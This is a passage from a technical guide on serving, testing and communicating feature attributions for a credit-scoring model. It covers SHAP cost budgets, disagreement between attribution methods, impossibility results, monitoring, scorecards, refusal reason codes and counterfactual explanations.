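| Placement | Path of the data | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
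| Inside the request | The service scores the applicant, runs the explainer and returns the decision and the attributions together | None after the decision, but the decision has to wait | Enough machines for the busiest moment |
| Queue after the response | The service returns the decision and puts the inputs and score in a queue, from which a separate program (a worker) takes them | Seconds when the queue is short, hours after a busy period | Enough machines for the average load |
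| Scheduled batches | A nightly job reads the day's decisions from storage and writes the attributions back | Up to a day | The same computing, but on machines that would otherwise be idle |
| On demand | Someone asks about a decision, and the service retrieves the stored inputs and the old model | The person waits for the retrieval and the calculation | Computing for a few cases, storage for all of them |

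### What goes wrong in each place

SageMaker Clarify, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), can explain a prediction while handling the request for it. According to AWS's *Online explainability with SageMaker Clarify*, an explainer program runs beside the deployed model, calls it for the extra predictions it needs, and returns the attributions with the original prediction. If the explainer needs too many predictions, the request may time out before it finishes, according to AWS's *Synthetic dataset*. The caller could then lose the prediction as well as the explanation, because both are in the same response. Adding the explainer also changes the response to a format that is incompatible with the old one, according to AWS's *Invoke the endpoint*, so software that reads the old format will need rewriting.

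Queuing explanations to be computed later keeps the decision fast, but the worker that computes them may use a different model or different data. Suppose the service declines an applicant at 11:59 with a score of −1.10, and the lender installs a new model at noon. At 12:05 a worker picks up the case and loads the current model, which gives the same applicant −1.27. The attributions will add up correctly to the new score, but they won't explain the original decision. To prevent this, the service should put the model version in the queue, along with the exact feature values, because a worker that fetches the credit history again may get a newer one. The worker should also compare its own score with the recorded one before it stores anything.

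Batch jobs can make the same mistake on a larger scale if two model versions made a day's decisions and the job uses only one. Their explanations also arrive too late for a customer who phones on the afternoon of the refusal. Batch jobs work better for engineers looking for a trend across thousands of cases, who can usually wait until morning.

On-demand explanation fails when the lender has not kept what the explanation requires. For example, an applicant may complain months later, after the lender has deleted the model or upgraded the attribution software to a version with different defaults. The lender could instead request explanations when it makes each decision, but only for some cases. Clarify accepts a setting with each request that switches explanations on or off, and AWS also lets customers write a filter that selects which records to explain. A lender could use either to explain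 only refusals.

### The X-SYS reference architecture

Many services need more than one of these placements. X-SYS, which Labarta and colleagues published in February 2026, is a general plan for a system that combines them and lets people explore explanations interactively. It has five components:

- XUI services (XUI is short for explanation user interface) display explanations and turn a user's clicks into requests.
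- Explanation services compute the attributions or other explanations.
- Model services run the model, keep its versions apart, and expose its internal values to methods that need them.
- Data services store inputs, reference datasets and finished explanations, again by version.
- Orchestration and governance routes requests between the other components, stores results for reuse, checks permissions and keeps an audit log.

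When a loan officer opens yesterday's refusal, for example, the interface requests an explanation from orchestration, which first looks for a stored one. If there is none, the explanation service gets the applicant's values from data services and runs the correct model version through model services. Orchestration also decides whether to do this immediately or in the background.

Labarta and colleagues designed the components around four quality attributes, which they abbreviate as STAR. Scalability is the capacity to handle more users and more kinds of use. Traceability lets auditors reconstruct a past explanation. Adaptability lets engineers add a new method without interrupting the service. Responsiveness means that users don't lose their train of thought while they wait. Labarta and colleagues cite research on human-computer interaction that puts the limit for that wait at about one second.

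Many explanation methods are slower than that, so X-SYS separates offline from online work. SemanticLens, the researchers' own implementation, lets users search an image model for the internal components that respond to a given concept. It prepares descriptions and pictures of these components in advance. When a user types "pasta", it only has to turn the word into an embedding and compare it with stored ones. A loan service can't prepare as much because it doesn't yet have future applicants' data, but it can choose the baseline rows and compute the model's outputs for them ahead of time.

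Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that X-SYS rests on this single implementation, and that they have not tested whether it helps designers or proposed systematic measurements under realistic load. An architect can use X-SYS as a checklist of parts, but not to predict how many requests a system will handle.

### Uber's integrated-gradients system

In October 2025 Uber described a system that explains neural networks on Michelangelo, the company's platform for training and running models. Michelangelo serves predictions for tasks such as detecting fraud and estimating arrival times. Most of the engineering went into making integrated gradients, a feature attribution method, work with models that other teams had built for other purposes.

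Michelangelo packages live models in portable formats that do not support gradients. The engineers changed the pipelines to also save each model in its original TensorFlow or PyTorch form (two common frameworks for building neural networks). The pipelines save the model's baseline settings and a description of its inputs with it. Anyone who copies this approach should check that the two versions give the same outputs, because otherwise the explanation describes a different model from the live one.

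A wrapper, which is code around each model, converts the inputs into the form the model expects and selects the output to explain, so the same attribution code can work with many models. Many of Uber's models also pass their raw output through a calibration layer that turns it into a more accurate probability. An explanation of the raw output would miss that step, so the wrapper attaches the calibration layer to the model and integrated gradients runs through both. This works because common calibration formulas have gradients.

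Categorical features required changes to the attribution software. Before it can compute attributions, it has to run the input and the baseline through the model as far as the embedding layer. Users must specify that layer, and they need detailed knowledge of the model to choose the right one.

New data can also contain a category that did not exist during training, such as a new payment method. The network has no embedding for it, so the calculation may crash or return invalid numbers. Uber's system either skips such an input or substitutes a safe default. Skipping leaves some of the least familiar cases unexplained. A default keeps the job running, but the explanation will be wrong unless the live model made the same substitution.

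The engineers used Ray, an open-source tool, to spread the calculation over many processors, which cut the running time by more than 80% in some cases. However, parallel processing does not reduce the total amount of computing.

One team used the system to find a feature that had been irrelevant in training but was dominant in production. The incoming data had shifted, and the team fixed the data pipeline. This kind of check would help a lender, who may wait months to learn which borrowers default and so can't quickly spot a fault from falling accuracy.

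Uber also compared integrated gradients with SHAP, LIME and XGBoost's built-in importance scores by perturbing the features each method ranked highest. Performance dropped most with the integrated-gradients ranking, but Uber didn't publish numbers showing how large the difference was.

Uber's system runs only offline, during training and evaluation or in an engineer's notebook. Uber was still exploring explanations for live requests and said the obstacle was the amount of computation they require. With 50 integration steps, for example, an explanation takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes through the network, while a prediction takes one forward pass.

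### Making each explanation cheaper

Choosing a method that exploits the model's structure usually reduces computation the most. In guidance from February 2022, AWS recommended TreeSHAP for tree ensembles, integrated gradients for neural networks, and KernelSHAP only where neither applies, because the computation KernelSHAP requires grows quickly with the number of features.

The easiest further way to reduce computation is to use fewer baseline rows. The amount of computation KernelSHAP needs is proportional to the number of rows, so going from 100 rows to 25 cuts it by three quarters but roughly doubles the random error from choosing the rows.

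Caching attributions, or storing them for reuse, does not reduce accuracy if the service reuses one only when the applicant's feature values, model version, baseline, value function and explained output are all the same. Two loan applicants rarely have identical feature values, so caching mostly helps when officers and auditors reopen the same case.

Another option is to accept a small error with a known limit. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, do this for models whose output is a product of one factor per feature, or a sum of such products. In the simplest version, an unknown feature has a factor of 1 and a known feature $j$ has a factor $u_j$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is then

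$$\phi_i=(u_i-1)\int_0^1\prod_{j\neq i}(1-t+t\,u_j)\,dt$$

where $t$ is the chance that each other feature is known, the same device as in Quadrature-TreeSHAP. For example, if missed payments double an applicant's relative risk and high debt triples it, someone with both has a relative risk of 6 instead of 1. Missed payments get $(2-1)\int_0^1(1+2t)\,dt=2$ and debt gets $(3-1)\int_0^1(1+t)\,dt=3$, which add up to the increase of 5.

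To compute the integral exactly, a program has to evaluate the product at about half as many points as there are features. Mohammadi and colleagues tested a survival model for brain cancer patients with 396,065 features, mostly chemical marks on DNA. The exact calculation used 198,033 points and took 311 seconds per patient on a GPU. Before it starts, QuadraSHAP can calculate from the factors how many points will keep the error below a chosen limit. For a limit of one millionth, it used 41 to 53 points and took 0.36 seconds. The error bound shrinks geometrically as the program adds points, much faster than the error of random sampling, so relaxing the limit to one tenth saved only another 0.01 seconds.

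These timings cover five patients and 30 baseline patients, and they exclude preparing the integration points. The limit also does not cover rounding errors or the choice of baseline patients. Tree ensembles have the required form, and so does logistic regression if the user explains the odds, but ordinary neural networks do not. A lender with shallow trees would gain little, because a path with six features needs only three points for an exact answer.

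For neural networks, an alternative is to train an explainer. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert, 2021) trains a second network to predict a model's Shapley values in one pass. KernelSHAP fits a new regression for every applicant, whereas FastSHAP trains a single network with a similar least-squares objective, so it does not need correct Shapley values as training data. On tables and images, Jethani and colleagues found it accurate and orders of magnitude faster than methods that compute each explanation from scratch. However, the lender would have to train a new explainer for every new version of the model, and the explainer could be badly wrong about an unusual applicant without any warning. Engineers can estimate how often this happens by checking a random sample of live cases with a slower method.

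### What the cloud platforms offer

Two of the largest cloud companies are withdrawing their attribution services. AWS closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026 and plans no new features, although existing customers can keep using it, according to its *Clarify availability change*. AWS directs customers to the open-source SHAP library, which Clarify uses, and to scheduled jobs that monitor how attributions change over time.

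Google Cloud stopped adding features to Vertex Explainable AI on 16 March 2026 and will shut it down a year later. It suggests SHAP and LIME as alternatives. Until the shutdown, customers can get sampled Shapley values, integrated gradients and a variant for image regions, either for single requests or in batches, according to Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI*. The service also returns an estimate of the approximation error with the attributions, which helps customers decide whether to use more samples.

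Microsoft still offers a dashboard for debugging models on its Azure platform. For tabular data, the dashboard trains a tree ensemble to imitate the customer's model and then applies TreeSHAP to the imitation, so the attributions are reliable only to the extent that the imitation matches the model. Microsoft's *Use the Python interpretability package to explain ML models & predictions (preview)* shows how Azure customers could also deploy an explainer beside a live model, but its instructions are for version 1 of the company's developer kit. Microsoft set support for that version to end on 30 June 2026. Existing code will continue to run, but later changes to the platform may break it.

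### A budget for the loan service

A lender starting now will therefore probably run an open-source library on its own machines, and has to estimate how many it needs. The load is the number of model evaluations per explanation multiplied by the number of explanations per second. For KernelSHAP with $B$ baseline rows and $n$ features, AWS's default settings give

$$\text{evaluations per explanation}=B\times\min(2n+2048,\;2^n-2)$$

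With three features, the formula gives six evaluations per baseline row, or 600 per explanation with 100 rows. If the service receives 20 applications per second at its busiest, explaining them all takes 12,000 evaluations per second, compared with 20 for the decisions alone. A machine that can score 50,000 rows per second would handle this easily.

A real credit model would have more features. With 20, the formula gives 2,088 evaluations per baseline row. In the table, the lender is assumed to receive an average of five applications per second over the day and to refuse 30% of them.

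| What the lender explains | Baseline rows | Evaluations per explanation | Explanations per second | Evaluations per second | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every application, inside the request | 100 | 208,800 | 20 | 4,176,000 | 84 |
| Every application, inside the request | 10 | 20,880 | 20 | 417,600 | 9 |
| Refusals, inside the request | 100 | 208,800 | 6 | 1,252,800 | 26 |
| Refusals, in a queue sized for the daily average | 100 | 208,800 | 1.5 | 313,200 | 7 |

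With 100 baseline rows, one machine takes 4.2 seconds per explanation, which is a long time to delay a decision; with 10 rows, it takes 0.4 seconds. The queue avoids this delay, but seven machines can't keep up at the busiest times. After an hour at the peak rate, about 15,600 explanations would be waiting, and clearing them would take more than two and a half hours even if no new refusals came in. If the lender explains refusals only on request, and one refused applicant in a hundred asks, one machine would need to run for about an hour and a half a day.

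Since the loan model is a tree ensemble, the lender can avoid most of this computation with TreeSHAP. Lundberg, Erion and Lee measured 0.08 seconds per explanation for a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features. At that speed, 20 explanations per second would take 1.6 seconds of computing per second, which two machines like theirs could handle inside the request. But they measured the path-dependent rule. If the lender wants the interventional rule, computing time again rises with the number of baseline rows, and the engineers should time it on their own model before promising an explanation with every decision.

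## When feature attributions disagree or mislead

A lender that runs a second attribution method on a refused applicant will often get a different ranking of reasons, even if both programs work correctly. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who used such methods in their daily work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the results conflict. Nearly all accepted that the numbers would differ, because LIME and SHAP calculate different quantities. They cared whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs.

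The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. Suppose one method gives the declined applicant +0.7 for missed payments, +0.4 for debt ratio and −0.2 for income, and another gives +0.5, +0.1 and +0.3. Both sets add up to +0.9, but they agree only in part:

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that appear in both lists | 1.00 |
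| Rank agreement | Share in the same position | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | Share with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two rankings, from −1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 0.67 |

Krishna and colleagues applied LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods to models for four datasets. One was COMPAS, which has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on it, ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. Too few samples can't explain this, because the researchers added samples until the attributions settled. Disagreement was stronger on a German credit dataset with 20 features, and stronger still on news articles, where most pairs of methods ranked fewer than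 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the features were regions. But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 across individual pixels.

Attribution methods can give correct numbers and still disagree, even about a model that anyone can read. For example, a model might score applicants by adding 0.3 per missed payment to 2 times the debt ratio. For an applicant with four missed payments and a debt ratio of 0.45, the gradients are 0.3 for missed payments and 2 for debt, so debt ranks first. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value gives 1.2 and 0.9, so missed payments rank first. Compared with a typical applicant who has three missed payments and a debt ratio of 0.25, the contributions are 0.3 and 0.4, so debt ranks first again.

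In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. About a third of the reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was. Another third concerned which explanation better matched the participant's intuition, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. Of the fourteen participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on a personal rule, such as a favourite algorithm, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two measured fidelity or something similar. The paper reports that 86% had no principled approach, which is twelve of these fourteen people.

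### What an attribution cannot predict

Even if attribution methods agreed, they might not tell an applicant whether earning a little more would improve the score. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; journal version 2024), Bilodeau and colleagues proved that an attribution may be no better than a guess for answering this question. Their theorem covers every method that is linear and has the completeness property from section 2. A method is linear if its attribution for a weighted sum of two models is the same weighted sum of their attributions. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

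The theorem also requires a class of models flexible enough for the output to bend between the baseline and the applicant, which neural networks easily are. Suppose two models use only income. Both give a risk of 0.30 at the baseline income of $40,000 and 0.40 at the applicant's income of $30,000, but at $32,000 one gives 0.35 and the other 0.45. With only one feature, completeness forces the attribution to be +0.10 for both models, so you can't tell from it whether earning $2,000 more would lower the risk or raise it. Including other features doesn't help, because adding either income curve to the same function of those features produces identical Shapley values.

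Formally, take any rule that reads an attribution and answers yes or no. Let its sensitivity be the chance of a correct yes, and its specificity the chance of a correct no, each for the least favourable model in the class. Then

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

Someone who ignores the attribution and says yes with probability $q$ gets $q+(1-q)=1$, so no such rule can guarantee a better result than guessing.

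This is a worst-case result, so attributions may still be informative about a particular network. It also doesn't prove that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, as Sarpong and Commey suggest. For a linear model, the attribution and the baseline together show the direction of the effect, and the gradient is enough for a very small change. But a tree ensemble could produce steps with the same values as the two income curves, so the lender can't assume that its model is safe. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to recourse (finding what a person could change to get a different decision) and to the search for spurious features. They recommend defining the task and then querying the model directly. In the example, running the model once at $32,000 answers the applicant's question about the score.

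*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) treats an attribution as a statistic, like a mean or a p-value, which summarises something complicated and is useful only for particular questions. Definitions of feature importance have diverged, whereas several quite different definitions of computability turned out to be equivalent, which suggested that they had captured the same concept. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) likewise traces most of the disagreement to how methods measure effects and which baselines they use, not to differences in quality.

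So a method that can't measure importance in general may still suit a narrower question, such as whether the loan model uses a forbidden feature like postcode. Under the interventional rule, any non-zero value from an exact calculation proves that it does, but a zero doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature, because positive and negative effects can cancel.

### Hiding a biased model

These limits apply even when everyone is honest. *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), a blog post about a research talk, distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A lender may not want to give the real reason for a refusal, because applicants could then make the smallest change that would reverse the decision.

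Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that the owner of a biased model can make its explanations look harmless. LIME and KernelSHAP explain a prediction by running the model on altered copies of the input, many of which combine values that no real person would have. A dishonest owner can exploit this by building a model that applies a biased rule to realistic inputs and an innocuous one to the artificial copies. The attributions then mostly describe the innocuous rule. In experiments on COMPAS and other real datasets, models whose predictions were extremely racist received innocuous explanations.

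The trick leaves decisions about real people unchanged, so an auditor with enough real cases can still compare the outcomes of different groups. Researchers have also tested ways to repair the explanations. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) looks for outputs that are unusual for their inputs. It detected manipulation and recovered the features that really mattered, more easily for SHAP than for LIME, whose altered copies are less realistic. But it needs realistic samples, which can be expensive to collect, and an owner who manipulates explanations only rarely is hard to catch. *SHLIME* (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment with combinations of LIME and SHAP, some of which detected the bias substantially better. An auditor who can inspect the model and its code needs either defence less.

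### Tests a team can run

The deletion test from section 1 also works for a loan applicant's features: the higher an attribution ranks a feature, the further the output should move without it. For the applicant with a risk of 0.70 from section 2, deleting one feature at a time gives:

| Feature | Shapley value | Fall in risk when deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.275 | 0.35 |
| Debt ratio | 0.15 | 0.20 |
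| Income | 0.075 | 0.10 |

The order matches, so the attribution passes. The sizes differ because deletion measures only what a feature adds after all the others. Some teams use a stricter measure called infidelity, the average squared gap between the change the attributions predict and the actual change. Even exact Shapley values have an error here by that measure.

A deletion test also requires a replacement value for the deleted feature, so it depends on the same kind of choice as the attribution. If the replacement is unrealistic, the output may change only because the input is unlike anything in the training data. Engineers can avoid this by deleting the top-ranked features from the whole dataset, training a new model and comparing its accuracy with that of a model trained after random deletions. This takes a lot of computation, and it measures which features contain useful information,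 not which ones the original model used. If debt ratio can stand in for missed payments, deleting missed payments will barely reduce accuracy, even if the original model relied entirely on that feature.

Randomisation tests check whether an attribution depends on the model at all. Engineers replace a network's learned weights with random numbers, or retrain the model on shuffled outcomes, and the attributions should change substantially. Guided backpropagation, which produces heatmaps of images, failed both versions of this test, according to Sarpong and Commey. Passing is only weak evidence that a method's attributions are meaningful, because a method that scrambled the weights into meaningless numbers would also pass.

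Repeating a KernelSHAP or LIME calculation with new random seeds reveals its sampling error. TreeSHAP gives the same numbers every time, whether or not they are useful. Retraining the model with a new seed is a more informative test. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. If one training run produces a model that relies mainly on missed payments and another produces an equally accurate model that relies mainly on debt, a faithful ranking must change between them, so it cannot be stable. Averaging attributions over many models makes the ranking more stable, but the result no longer describes the single model that the lender deployed.

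Engineers can also change an applicant's data slightly and check whether the attributions stay similar. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rethinking Robustness* that such tests largely ignore changes in the model's output. If a tiny change in income makes the score jump, the attribution should change too, and the test has exposed a weakness in the network, not in the attribution method.

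When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey suggest checking that both explain the same output and group the features in the same way, then comparing their value functions and baselines, and then rerunning each with more compute. Only a difference that remains after these steps is a substantive disagreement. Agreement doesn't establish faithfulness, since engineers can train a network to make explainers agree, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) shows. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) recommends testing every model with several methods. It reports 1.3% variation between methods for one image network and 17.3% degradation for another. On this basis, it favors the first network where explanations are critical, but the figures measure whether the explanations are consistent, not whether they are right.

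Engineers can check an attribution method against a known answer by planting a fault. They add an artificial shortcut to the training data, such as a meaningless code that always accompanies default, confirm that the trained model uses it, and see whether the method ranks it near the top. Success shows that the method can find that kind of fault, though it may miss subtler ones. Several of these tests are worth running, because a method that comes first on one measure often comes last on another.

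### Monitoring attributions over time

The same attributions can help a team detect problems once a model is live. The team records each feature's average attribution, and its average size regardless of sign, over a reference period, then compares these with each new week's figures and investigates large changes. Uber's engineers found their faulty data pipeline through a feature whose importance had changed.

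The team has to keep the baseline fixed. Suppose each missed payment adds 0.35 to the loan score, and the average applicant's missed payments rise from one to two. Measured against the original baseline, the average attribution rises from 0 to 0.35. If the software refreshes the baseline every week, the average stays at 0 and doesn't show the shift. A new version of the model or the attribution software can also make the average jump, so the team should record which versions it used.

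A model can become less accurate while its feature attributions stay the same. Attributions depend only on the model and its inputs, so they won't change if a recession makes the same kinds of borrowers default more often. The lender still has to check predictions against repayments once those are known.

Published evidence on long-term monitoring is scarce. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) describes a year of monitoring an unnamed firm's fraud detection model, which handled 50,000 transactions a day. Pathak defines "explainability debt" as the share of decisions whose explanations fall below a quality threshold. Half of the quality score measures how much of the prediction the top eight SHAP features account for, 30% measures agreement between SHAP and LIME, and 20% measures stability over time. In weekly samples of 500 decisions, the debt rose from 0.11 at launch to 0.23 a year later, while accuracy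 remained at 98.46%. Pathak attributes most of the rise to a change in how often customers made transactions.

This is one author's report, and nobody has replicated it. Its figures also conflict. The stated growth of 0.008 a week would add about 0.4 over a year, not 0.12. Pathak says the debt breached its limit in week 52, but 0.23 is below the stated limit of 0.25. And if 12% of transactions had a debt of 0.62, they would account for about a third of the total, not the reported 78%. Another problem with the definition is that a decision can lose points merely because SHAP and LIME measure different things. The case study suggests a monitoring metric, but it is not good evidence that the metric can predict a failed audit.

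### Models that people can read directly

A lender could avoid many of these problems by using a model that needs no separate explanation. An additive model calculates one number from each feature and adds them up, so a person can plot each feature's effect as a curve. A scorecard is a simpler version with a fixed number of points for each range of values:

| Feature | Range and points |
|---|---|
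| Starting score | −2.6 |
| Missed payments | None: 0; one or two: +0.5; three or more: +1.0 |
| Debt ratio | Under 30%: 0; 30% to 40%: +0.3; over 40%: +0.7 |
| Monthly income | Under $3,000: 0; $3,000 or more: −0.2 |

An applicant with three missed payments, a debt ratio of 45% and an income of $3,500 scores −1.1, which corresponds to a default risk of 25%. With two missed payments, the score would be −1.6 and the risk 17%, below the lender's threshold of 20%. A reader can therefore use the table to work out how changing an input would change the score, which Bilodeau and colleagues showed may be impossible from an attribution. The attribution alone wouldn't be enough here, because it leaves out the points for all the other ranges.

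In a 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the best-known case for readable models, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged developers to use them for high-stakes decisions rather than try to explain black boxes. Rudin argues that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful, or it would be equivalent to the model and make the model unnecessary. It must therefore be wrong in some cases, and users may not know which. Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, add that many different models often have almost the same accuracy, so a developer may be able to choose a readable one with little or no loss of accuracy. Finding the best model with only a few features is computationally hard,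 but Vidal and Ferry report that general-purpose optimisation software has become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s.

Krishna and colleagues did not set out to test this argument, but they published the accuracy of the models in their disagreement study. Logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of features converted to a probability, did about as well as the more complex models:

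| Model | COMPAS | German credit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84% | 74% |
| Boosted trees | 83% | 69% |
| Random forest | 82% | 75% |
| Neural network | 84% | 70% |

These results are inconclusive. The German test set had 200 applicants, so each figure has a standard error of about three percentage points. The COMPAS models predicted the risk group that another algorithm had assigned, not whether defendants reoffended. Neither dataset is large, and the comparison includes no scorecard or additive model with curves. A lender should train a readable model and a complex one on its own data, compare them on recent applicants, and decide whether any improvement from the complex model justifies the loss of transparency.

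Rudin's argument is weaker for images and free text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself and the useful patterns combine many inputs. The insurance assistant can't do its job with a scorecard, and a company that buys a vendor's model usually can't replace its internals. Even in lending, a scorecard with hundreds of features would be hard to read. A readable model can still be arbitrary. If two features are nearly interchangeable, a method that favours few features may keep one and drop the other, and slightly different training data could reverse the choice.

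### The July 2026 reporting checklist

For teams that continue to use attributions, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist, published in July 2026. They illustrate it with TreeSHAP on a credit-risk model:

| What to report | Credit-risk example |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output explained | Boosted trees; probability of default for one applicant |
| 2. Features, grouping and display | 14 columns of the credit dataset |
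| 3. Baseline | 1,000 rows from the training data |
| 4. Value function or method of altering inputs | Interventional rule |
| 5. Path or sampling design | Exact TreeSHAP calculation |
| 6. Mathematical guarantees | The standard Shapley properties, including completeness |
| 7. Approximation error and random seeds | No sampling error |
| 8. Randomisation test | Passed; similarity below 0.1 after randomising the model |
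| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Infidelity of 0.012 when noise is added to the inputs |
| 10. Known failure modes | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

The checklist is a proposal, not an agreed standard, and the example does not fully comply with it. Item 9 requires measures of both stability and faithfulness, but the example gives only infidelity, which measures faithfulness. "No sampling error" is true of the TreeSHAP calculation, but a different draw of 1,000 baseline rows would change the attributions. The checklist also has no item for the question the reader wants the attribution to answer. Given the results of Bilodeau and colleagues, a lender should add that question as the first line, along with the reason an attribution can answer it.

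## Turning attributions into reasons for the person affected

An applicant refused credit usually wants to know why the lender said no and what would change the answer. Attributions help answer the first question once the lender translates them into reason codes, which are standard statements of the main reasons for a decision. Answering the second question requires a separate calculation.

### From attributions to a refusal letter

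Suppose the lender's model takes six inputs. It converts each into points, measured in log-odds, and adds them to a starting score of −2.9. The lender declines anyone with a default risk of 20% or more, which means a score of about −1.39 or higher. The table shows one declined applicant's points beside the average points of three groups that could serve as the baseline.

| Column | This applicant | All applicants | Approved applicants | Narrowly approved applicants |
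|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed card payments | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Missed loan payments | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Debt ratio | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Short credit history | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Recent credit applications | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Income | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.30 | 0.05 |
| Score | −1.1 | −2.0 | −2.7 | −1.5 |

Because this model only adds, a column's attribution under the interventional rule is the applicant's points minus the group's average. The two missed-payment columns describe the same problem, so the lender combines them:

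| Possible reason | Against all applicants | Against approved | Against narrowly approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +0.25 | +0.50 | +0.10 |
| Debt ratio | +0.35 | +0.40 | +0.15 |
| Short credit history | +0.30 | +0.35 | +0.30 |
| Recent credit applications | +0.10 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Income | −0.10 | +0.20 | −0.15 |

Each baseline gives a different top reason for refusal. Missed payments rank first when the baseline is approved applicants, who rarely have any, but last of the three remaining reasons when it is people who were only just approved, many of whom had missed payments too. Income counts in this applicant's favour when the baseline is all applicants, because the applicant earns more than their average, but becomes a reason for refusal when the baseline is approved applicants, who earn more on average.

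The official interpretation of Regulation B, the US rule on credit refusals, accepts a comparison with all applicants or with those at or slightly above the passing score, and any other method that gives substantially similar results. Using the average approved applicant instead produces a different first reason here and adds income to the list, so a US lender that prefers this baseline should check how often its results differ from those of the two named comparisons. A comparison with narrowly approved applicants probably comes closest to answering the applicant's question, since it shows what separated this case from approval, but a small lender may have too few such cases for a stable average.

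Grouping related columns also affects how reasons rank. Measured against approved applicants, each of the two missed-payment columns has an attribution of only +0.25 and would rank below debt ratio and credit history. Combined, they rank first and take up one line of the letter instead of two. A group can also be too broad, since "credit record" could cover four of the six columns and would give the applicant almost no information.

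The lender then drops any feature that counted in the applicant's favour and keeps those that counted most against them. The official interpretation sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help.

The last step is to put the remaining factors into words. Some items on the checklist in Regulation B's sample form fit well. "Excessive obligations in relation to income" describes the debt ratio, and "limited credit experience" is close enough to a short credit history. But the item for income is "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", and this model does not use the amount requested, so that reason would describe a comparison that was never made. Someone who knows what each column contains should check every reason code against its column, and check again when the columns change.

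Some refusals come from a fixed rule rather than the model. If a rule rejects anyone with a recent bankruptcy, the letter should give that rule as the reason and should not list attributions for a score that played no part in the decision.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to a person's data that would have altered the outcome. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed these explanations in 2017, partly because they can help people contest a decision without opening up the model. In a common form, a program looks for an altered applicant $x'$ that solves

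$$\min_{x'}\ \sum_j\frac{|x_j-x'_j|}{s_j}\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')<t$$

where $f$ is the default risk, $t$ is the threshold and $s_j$ is the typical spread of feature $j$ among applicants. Dividing by the spread puts dollars, percentages and missed payments on one scale.

Which change counts as the smallest depends on a scale that the lender chose. The applicant from the scorecard in section 4 had three missed payments, a debt ratio of 45% and a monthly income of $3,500. One fewer missed payment would have led to approval, and so would a debt ratio of 40%, which would have lowered the risk to 18.2%. If the typical spread is 10 percentage points for debt ratio and one payment for missed payments, the distances are 0.5 and 1, so the program recommends reducing debt. If the spread of debt ratios is only 4 points, the distance for debt rises to 1.25, and the program recommends fewer missed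 payments instead.

An applicant can't undo a missed payment and can only wait for the oldest one to drop out of the twelve-month window. Engineers usually account for such limits by marking which features can change and in which direction, to rule out suggestions such as becoming younger or having opened an account ten years ago.

Features also depend on each other. On this scorecard, a higher income earns no further points directly, but it lowers the debt ratio. A program that varies one column at a time would leave the ratio unchanged and so show no benefit from a pay rise. The applicant repays $1,575 a month, which is 45% of a $3,500 income. Raising the income to about $3,940 would bring the ratio down to 40%, and so would cutting the repayments by $175 a month. Which is easier depends on the applicant's circumstances, and the lender may know very little about those, so listing two or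 three alternatives is safer than choosing one.

The explanation can also go out of date. Suppose the applicant spends six months getting the debt ratio down to 40%, and in the meantime the lender lowers its risk threshold from 20% to 18%. The applicant's estimated risk is now 18.2%, so the lender refuses again. A change of model could also lead to a second refusal. The lender can honour the old terms for a fixed period, which means accepting some loans it would now decline, or it can recommend a larger change than the minimum, which requires more of the applicant. The letter should at least state that it explains a past decision and doesn't guarantee approval later.

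### US law

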